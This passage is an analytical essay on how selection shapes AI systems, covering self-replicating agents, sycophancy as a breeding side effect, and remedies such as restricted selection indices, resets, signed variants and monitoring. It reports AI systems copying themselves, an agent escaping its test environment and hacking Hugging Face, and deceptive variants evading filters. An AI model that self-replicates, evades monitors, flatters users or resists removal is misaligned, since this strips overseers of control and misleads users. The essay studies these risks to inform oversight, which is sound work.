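Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in which language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could lead to the ecosystem scenario. One of Boudry's readers made a similar argument, citing an incident in which an agent system built on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

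A system that can copy itself will establish a population only if each copy makes, on average, more than one lasting copy before somebody removes it. Suppose every copy attacks 20 machines. If 4% of the attacks succeed, each copy makes 0.8 copies on average, and a line that starts with one copy will reach a total of about five, counting the first, before it dies out. If 6% succeed, each copy makes 1.2 and the line can grow indefinitely. A small improvement in the agents or a small lapse by the defenders could therefore turn a line that would die out into one that can keep growing.

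Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He doubts that the result would be catastrophic. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without either winning, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The evidence from feral organisms is mixed. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have returned to the wild, notes that domestication can make living there harder, but that some manage it anyway, often to people's frustration. One of Boudry's readers adds that feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into them. Escaped AI might likewise stay fairly docile at first, but how long that lasted would depend on what helped it spread.

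Both sides would benefit from a way to measure where a system falls between breeder and ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction without such a measure. One candidate is the average number of lasting copies that each copy makes without human help. It has a natural threshold at one, but it wouldn't count the copies that people make.

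### Breeders who get what they never chose

Boudry replies to the ecology comparison that selection by many people is still human selection. Thousands of people, deciding separately and often unconsciously, also produced medieval crops and dog breeds. Since people want different things, he expects AI to branch out as dogs did, which would make it less likely to converge on a selfish type. He compares AI selected for engagement to cigarettes, where the harm is real but comes from people who want profit.

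He is right that this is not blind selection, but breeders have often produced changes they never planned. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin described *unconscious selection*, in which people breed from their best animals and alter the breed over generations without meaning to. One of Darwin's examples is two flocks of Leicester sheep that looked like different varieties after more than fifty years of separate breeding, although both came from the same stock and neither had been mixed with other sheep. Drift may have contributed, as it would in any small population.

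Darwin also described side effects, such as the imperfect teeth of hairless dogs. He concluded that breeders who keep selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich give the example of potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. The breeders controlled every plant without controlling all its traits. The collapse of accuracy in the token market was the same kind of side effect.

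When many groups select agents for different traits, the largest change can be a side effect, in a trait that none of them selected for. Suppose ten groups of users each do a tenth of all copying, and each group selects for a different skill. The skills are unrelated to one another, but each has a correlation of 0.3 with the number of permissions an agent has, because more access helps a little with everything. Suppose also that each group's choices raise its preferred skill by one standard deviation among the agents it copies. Across the population, each skill rises by only 0.1 standard deviations, since nine of the ten groups ignore it. The number of permissions rises by 0.3 standard deviations, because all ten groups' choices increase it.

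So Boudry's expectation of branching is reasonable for traits that people choose, but a trait that is useful for almost any purpose could still become common everywhere. Power-seeking is worrying for this reason, although the example requires only that agents differ in their permissions. The correlation of 0.3 is assumed, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. Users who worry about security would also favor agents with fewer permissions.

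### What each side predicts

Both sides expect selection for engagement wherever somebody profits from it, so a rise in engagement doesn't show which side is right. If the selectors are in control, a side effect they dislike should decline soon after they notice it, so such traits are a better test. Boudry says that AI companies invariably respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. But they don't respond that way to every unwelcome trait. xAI, for example, released Grok 4.1 with a higher sycophancy score than its predecessor's on the company's own test. Boudry himself describes current AI as "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic" because of the pressure to make it obedient and helpful, which is a fair description of domestication producing a trait that many of the selectors find annoying.

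The evidence on persistence fits the breeder view better so far. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the protests, and no model has stopped its developer from withdrawing it from sale. Hendrycks is right that the AI system that is harder to deactivate will be the one left, but this is sorting, not cumulative selection. If Müller and colleagues are right about open models, cumulative selection should occur mainly where many people hold copies. Each year's open models and shared prompts should then be harder to remove than the previous year's, while closed models should show no such trend, because one company controls every copy. The same trend among closed models would be more troubling, and hard for Boudry to explain.

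For resource capture, who bears the consequences of heavy use may matter more than who controls copying. In the token market, agents paid for their own tokens, and selection made them frugal. In the forest example, which has many breeders, heavy users shifted much of the harm onto others, and imitation spread heavy use. Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can have unintended results, and they rely on regulation, liability and consumer preferences to prevent the worst ones. Those can work if they make users pay for what they take, but consumer preference alone won't make them pay, since each consumer is better off with the more aggressive agent.

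Agents that copy themselves would have to obtain computing power and avoid removal to leave any descendants, so persistence and resource capture would contribute directly to their fitness. Engagement would matter only if it helped them do this, for instance by persuading people to give them money. Müller and colleagues are therefore most worried about the scenario in which resource capture needs no human preference to drive it.

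### Whether variants have to copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich call a self-aware AI selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its information at others' expense. Part of their dispute comes from this difference in definition. A population could be full of agents that are selfish by Hendrycks's definition, even if none of them had its own continued existence as an unconditional goal.

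Pilgrim and colleagues found something similar in the token market. They note that agents that keep their costs down while giving useless answers resemble Hendrycks's selfish agents, although no agent was pursuing its own interests. They also cite Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (2026) among works that warn of uncontrolled AI evolution. As its title suggests, someone can take the danger seriously without accepting Hendrycks's explanation.

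The table compares four of the earlier cases.

| Case | What decided which variants spread | Did they copy themselves? | Unintended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token market | The researchers' rules | No | Answers that were almost always wrong |
| HH | OpenAI's choice, partly based on return rates | No | Flattery, though training probably caused much of it |
| Games in groups of 64 | Users who tended to copy higher earners | No | Earnings of 4% to 23% of the possible range |
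| Tierra | Success at copying before removal | Yes | Parasites |

Unintended goals can therefore arise without autonomous copying, as long as the criterion for copying differs from what people want or an unwanted trait accompanies one that meets the criterion. Boudry and Friederich's argument leaves this possibility open, because they argue against the much stronger claim that domesticated AI will evolve a drive for dominance.

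Control over copying matters more for correcting a result than for causing it. OpenAI could withdraw HH within days because it controlled every copy. The researchers who ran the token market could have changed the payment rule whenever they liked. In the games, though, each simulated user controlled only one assistant, and nobody controlled the whole population. A user in a group of 64 who switched to a generous assistant would have earned less and changed almost nothing. When control of copying is split among many people, they can be as unable to correct a bad result as if nobody had control, unless they can agree on a rule or somebody imposes one.

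## Changing what gets selected

In the forest example, heavy users earn twice as much as light users in every mixed group. A fine of more than half a heavy user's earnings would stop heavy use from spreading, if somebody could measure use and collect the fine. This remedy changes the payoffs that guide what people copy. Other remedies change which edits people make, what copies inherit, how fast copying happens, or which agents compete. Researchers have tried few of these on deployed agents, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

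### Choosing by a different criterion

In the earlier A/B test example, return rate and flattery had a correlation of 0.5, so a company that kept the version with the highest return rate out of five also raised flattery by about 0.6 standard deviations. The company could instead rank the versions by return rate minus half their flattery score, with both measured in standard deviations. The winner would be no more flattering than average, and the company would still get 87% of the original gain in return rate. Animal breeders call such a score a restricted selection index and use it to improve one trait while holding another steady.

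This works only as well as the test measures flattery. Suppose the test's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with real flattery and its errors are unrelated to return rate. A company that holds the test score steady will still raise real flattery by about 0.3 standard deviations per round, more than half the original increase.

There is some evidence that a good selection criterion can counteract a harmful copying bias. When models trained on their own output, keeping the best 70% of passages preserved much more structure than keeping a random 70%. The main drawback is the checking required. In the token market, customers would have had to check roughly two thirds of the answers for accuracy to be profitable.

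A good average may also not be enough. In Harris's model, nearly all programs can end up close to the maximum fitness while some less fit ones remain. If a single badly misaligned program can cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome may still be disastrous.

### OpenAI's release process since April 2025

Before the HH episode, OpenAI's launch-blocking safety checks mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to also block launches over problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said it would weight user feedback heavily towards long-term satisfaction.

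The new policy in effect lets expert testers override the A/B test when they have doubts about a candidate. Testers will sometimes be wrong, so the policy will also block some sound candidates. For example, if one candidate in ten has a serious hidden fault, and testers object to 70% of the faulty candidates and 20% of the sound ones, they will block 7 faulty and 18 sound candidates out of every 100. The policy could still be worthwhile if a bad launch does much more harm than a delayed good one.

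Outsiders can't easily tell how well the changes have worked. OpenAI does not seem to have described a launch that it blocked because of qualitative signals, but a blocked launch might leave no public trace. The company made GPT-5 less validating, then set a target for more daily users two months later, so the pressure to increase use had not gone away. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was increasingly emphasizing that ChatGPT should contradict users when they are wrong, so the company evidently did not consider the problem solved.

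TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* mentions users who find the flattery as bad as ever, although the reporter found otherwise in five tests. Neither the complaints nor five tests are enough to establish whether the flattery has lessened. Sycophancy scores for every candidate since early 2025, including the rejected ones, would be much better evidence.

Release rules are also limited because they can only choose among the candidates that training produces. If all of them are sycophantic, blocking the launch gains time, but the next candidates will be sycophantic too unless the training changes. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) said that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

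### Limiting and reviewing edits

Edits can damage a text even if nobody prefers the damaged version. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) reports a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

Exact copying would prevent this loss, but it would also prevent improvements. It would not stop selection among existing variants, which probably caused much of the change in the accuracy market.

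Reviewing edits is less drastic, and it looks practical for system prompts. If OpenCode changed its instructions or tool descriptions as often as the average coding agent in the study of system prompts, a reviewer would have had about 270 changes to read in fourteen months, or one every day and a half. Most would have been short. Predicting the effects of a change is harder than reading it, as the token market's silent prompts showed, so a review should include running the new prompt.

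### Resetting what agents inherit

A company can also limit how far changes accumulate by regularly clearing agents' memories or restarting them from a reviewed prompt. Suppose an unwanted variant starts as 1% of a population and has a 10% advantage per week. After a year, it will make up about 59%. If the company restores the original mix every twelve weeks, the variant will never rise much above 3%.

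The same reset would hold back a useful variant just as effectively, unless reviewers notice it and add it to the approved set. Users would also lose whatever their agents had remembered about them. Some agents have no natural point to restart. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and subordinate agents during one continuous run.

A company should also restart from a version that passed an independent review, even if another version scored higher. In Harris's model, locked copies preserve whatever has scored well, including deception if it raises the score.

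### Slowing copying down

Slower copying gives people more time to notice a problem, though it doesn't change where selection leads. If OpenAI had given HH to 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users for the first week, about 5 million people would have used it instead of 500 million.

A slow rollout would have helped only if OpenAI had also looked for flattery or asked users about it, because the A/B test was already a small release and the users in it liked HH. Volunteers in an early test can describe what bothers them, which OpenAI can't learn from return rates, but they may differ from other users. Slow rollouts also delay good updates, including corrections.

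Hammond and colleagues recommend gradual deployment for another reason, which is that many agents running on the same model can fail in the same way at once. They also suggest using a variety of models and watching for agents whose behaviour becomes correlated.

### Groups, reputation and shared rules

Splitting a shared resource among small groups might help, because imitation did less damage in small groups than in large ones. However, it requires more separate resources, and chance has more influence in a small group. People would still need to compare their results with those of a wider population, because imitation within one small group can favour whoever contributes least.

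Reputation helps less reliably, since agents in the donor game often failed to build cooperation even though they could see how generous their partners had been. The evidence for binding rules is stronger, because Moltbook's strict limits on new agents worked much better than its optional advice. Those limits depended on a single platform that could set rules for everyone.

How people compare agents may also matter. Hammond and colleagues warn that selecting agents by their performance relative to others could favour aggression and spite, because one agent's loss becomes another's gain. They list this among the largely unanswered research questions. Comparing agents trained on relative scores with agents trained on absolute scores would test it directly.

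Hammond and colleagues also want developers to evaluate agents in populations. An agent that works well with partners like itself may do badly among malicious ones, so the test population should be varied. Some tests should include "honeypots", situations in which an agent could cheat others and has reason to think nobody is watching. Simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would be too expensive, so they suggest training smaller models to imitate them within a limited domain. Developers would need to check whether the results carry over to the full population, since even groups of the same model can settle on different conventions when the number of agents changes.

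### Keeping reproduction under human control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose controlling replication, heredity and selection together. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they want humans to approve before an AI system deploys or hosts itself. They would also require developers to record and review where adapters and merges come from. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, and a merge combines the weights of several models. They also propose routine tests that penalize deception, along with licensing, staged releases and audits.

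Rana and Singh try to make such proposals enforceable. They would first ask whether a system can copy itself, keep changes, produce new variants, undergo selection and act on the outside world. For high-impact systems, they would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also require variants to be "signed and revocable." A computer that checks digital signatures can confirm that a file hasn't changed since its review and can reject the file if its signature has been revoked, but computers that don't check signatures aren't protected.

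These are proposals, and nobody seems to have tested the full set on an evolving population of agents. Their drawbacks depend on how strictly governments apply them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised, absolute and complete. That would rule out publishing a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can copy them. Requiring human approval is less restrictive, but if Hendrycks is right about competition, companies will be tempted to drop it after a few months without problems.

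Boudry objects that precaution has costs of its own. The Rio Declaration, which Müller and colleagues quote in favour of precaution, gives this objection some support because it calls only for "cost-effective measures". Even their principle therefore requires comparing costs. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which is the easiest measure to justify by that comparison.

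### When a filter breeds resistance

Müller et al. argue that an imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever evades it. Antibiotics, for example, kill susceptible bacteria, and the resistant ones then multiply with less competition.

A filter for deceptive prompts could have the same effect. For example, a test might catch 90% of ordinary deceptive variants in each round, but only 10% of those with a certain quirk. If 100 of 10,000 deceptive variants have the quirk and no new copies are made, about 10 ordinary variants and 73 quirky ones remain after three rounds. The test has removed over 99% of the deceptive variants, but it will catch only about 20% of the remaining ones in the next round.

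Whether the quirky variants then spread depends on how often they are copied. If each one that escapes leaves 1.2 copies for every copy an honest variant leaves, their number relative to honest variants grows by 8% per round, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. But the quirk may make deception less effective, and if they leave only 1.05 copies, their relative number falls by about 5% per round.

Evading detection sometimes makes a tactic work less well. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wellman on spoofing, a way of misleading other traders in a market. Spoofers could adapt to get past better and better detectors, but their spoofing became less effective. Similarly, strange spellings can get spam past a filter, but they make the message less convincing.

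In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that imperfect attempts to remove AI in the wild would select for AI that is harder to remove. But he points out that computer viruses that change their own code evade defenses only for a while, because defenders update their software long before every computer is infected. He thinks people will need obedient AI systems to hunt down the others.

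Much depends on how often defenders update their tests compared with how often variants are copied. A variant that gains 8% per round grows by 26% over three rounds and about a thousandfold over ninety, as long as it remains rare. A company that improves its tests every three months can keep up if it releases a new model once a month, but probably not if users copy and edit prompts every day.

Resistance is therefore more likely among open models, shared prompts and agents that copy themselves, particularly if evasion has little downside and copies inherit it reliably. Defenders are more likely to succeed when one company holds every copy and can withdraw or retrain them. They don't need to catch every evader, as long as evaders spread more slowly than the rest on average. But this has to be true even of the best evader that repeated copying and editing can produce, and nobody knows in advance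 how good that evader will be.

### Monitoring traits that nobody selects for

A company could look for unintended changes with a fairly simple routine:

1. Record each variant's parents, the edits to it, the candidates it competed with and the reason for choosing it. Rana and Singh recommend lineage records of this kind for system prompts, memories, tools and several other components.
2. Run the same tests on every candidate, including those the company rejects. The tests should cover traits that nobody is trying to change, such as flattery, manipulative farewells, tokens per task, requests for permissions and objections to replacement.
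3. Compare the chosen variant with the average candidate, and the average candidate with the previous release.
4. Keep old variants. If a tester says that a new model feels off, turn the complaint into a test and run it on the old ones too.
5. Keep some tests from the people who build and choose the variants, because a trait is no longer untargeted once they start using its test to make decisions.

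The candidates' average score is the neutral baseline, because choosing at random would give that score on average. For example, if the previous release scored 2 for flattery, the candidates average 2.1 and the chosen one scores 2.4, then training or editing added 0.1 and the choice added 0.3. In that case, the company should change its selection criterion first. If training or editing had added 0.3 and the choice only 0.1, it should look at its training or editing first.

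The company can't tell selection from luck after one release. If it always picks the candidate with the highest return rate out of five, and return rate has a 0.5 correlation with flattery, the accumulated effect of its choices will take about twelve releases to reach two standard deviations of what random choice would produce. At Meta's pace, that is about a year. The company can act on a harmful trait sooner, but it may need that long to be confident about the cause.

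The tests are cheap for a large company. Estimating to within two percentage points how often a variant flatters users takes at most about 2,400 conversations. Testing five candidates for ten such traits would take 120,000 conversations per release, or fewer if one conversation can test several traits. Shared prompts and skills are harder to monitor because there is no list of rejected candidates, so the researcher has to estimate selection from copy counts, which are subject to confounding.

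A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses would also usually not appear in a few thousand conversations. A company would have to search records of real use to find such failures, and it would need to be able to withdraw the variant quickly.
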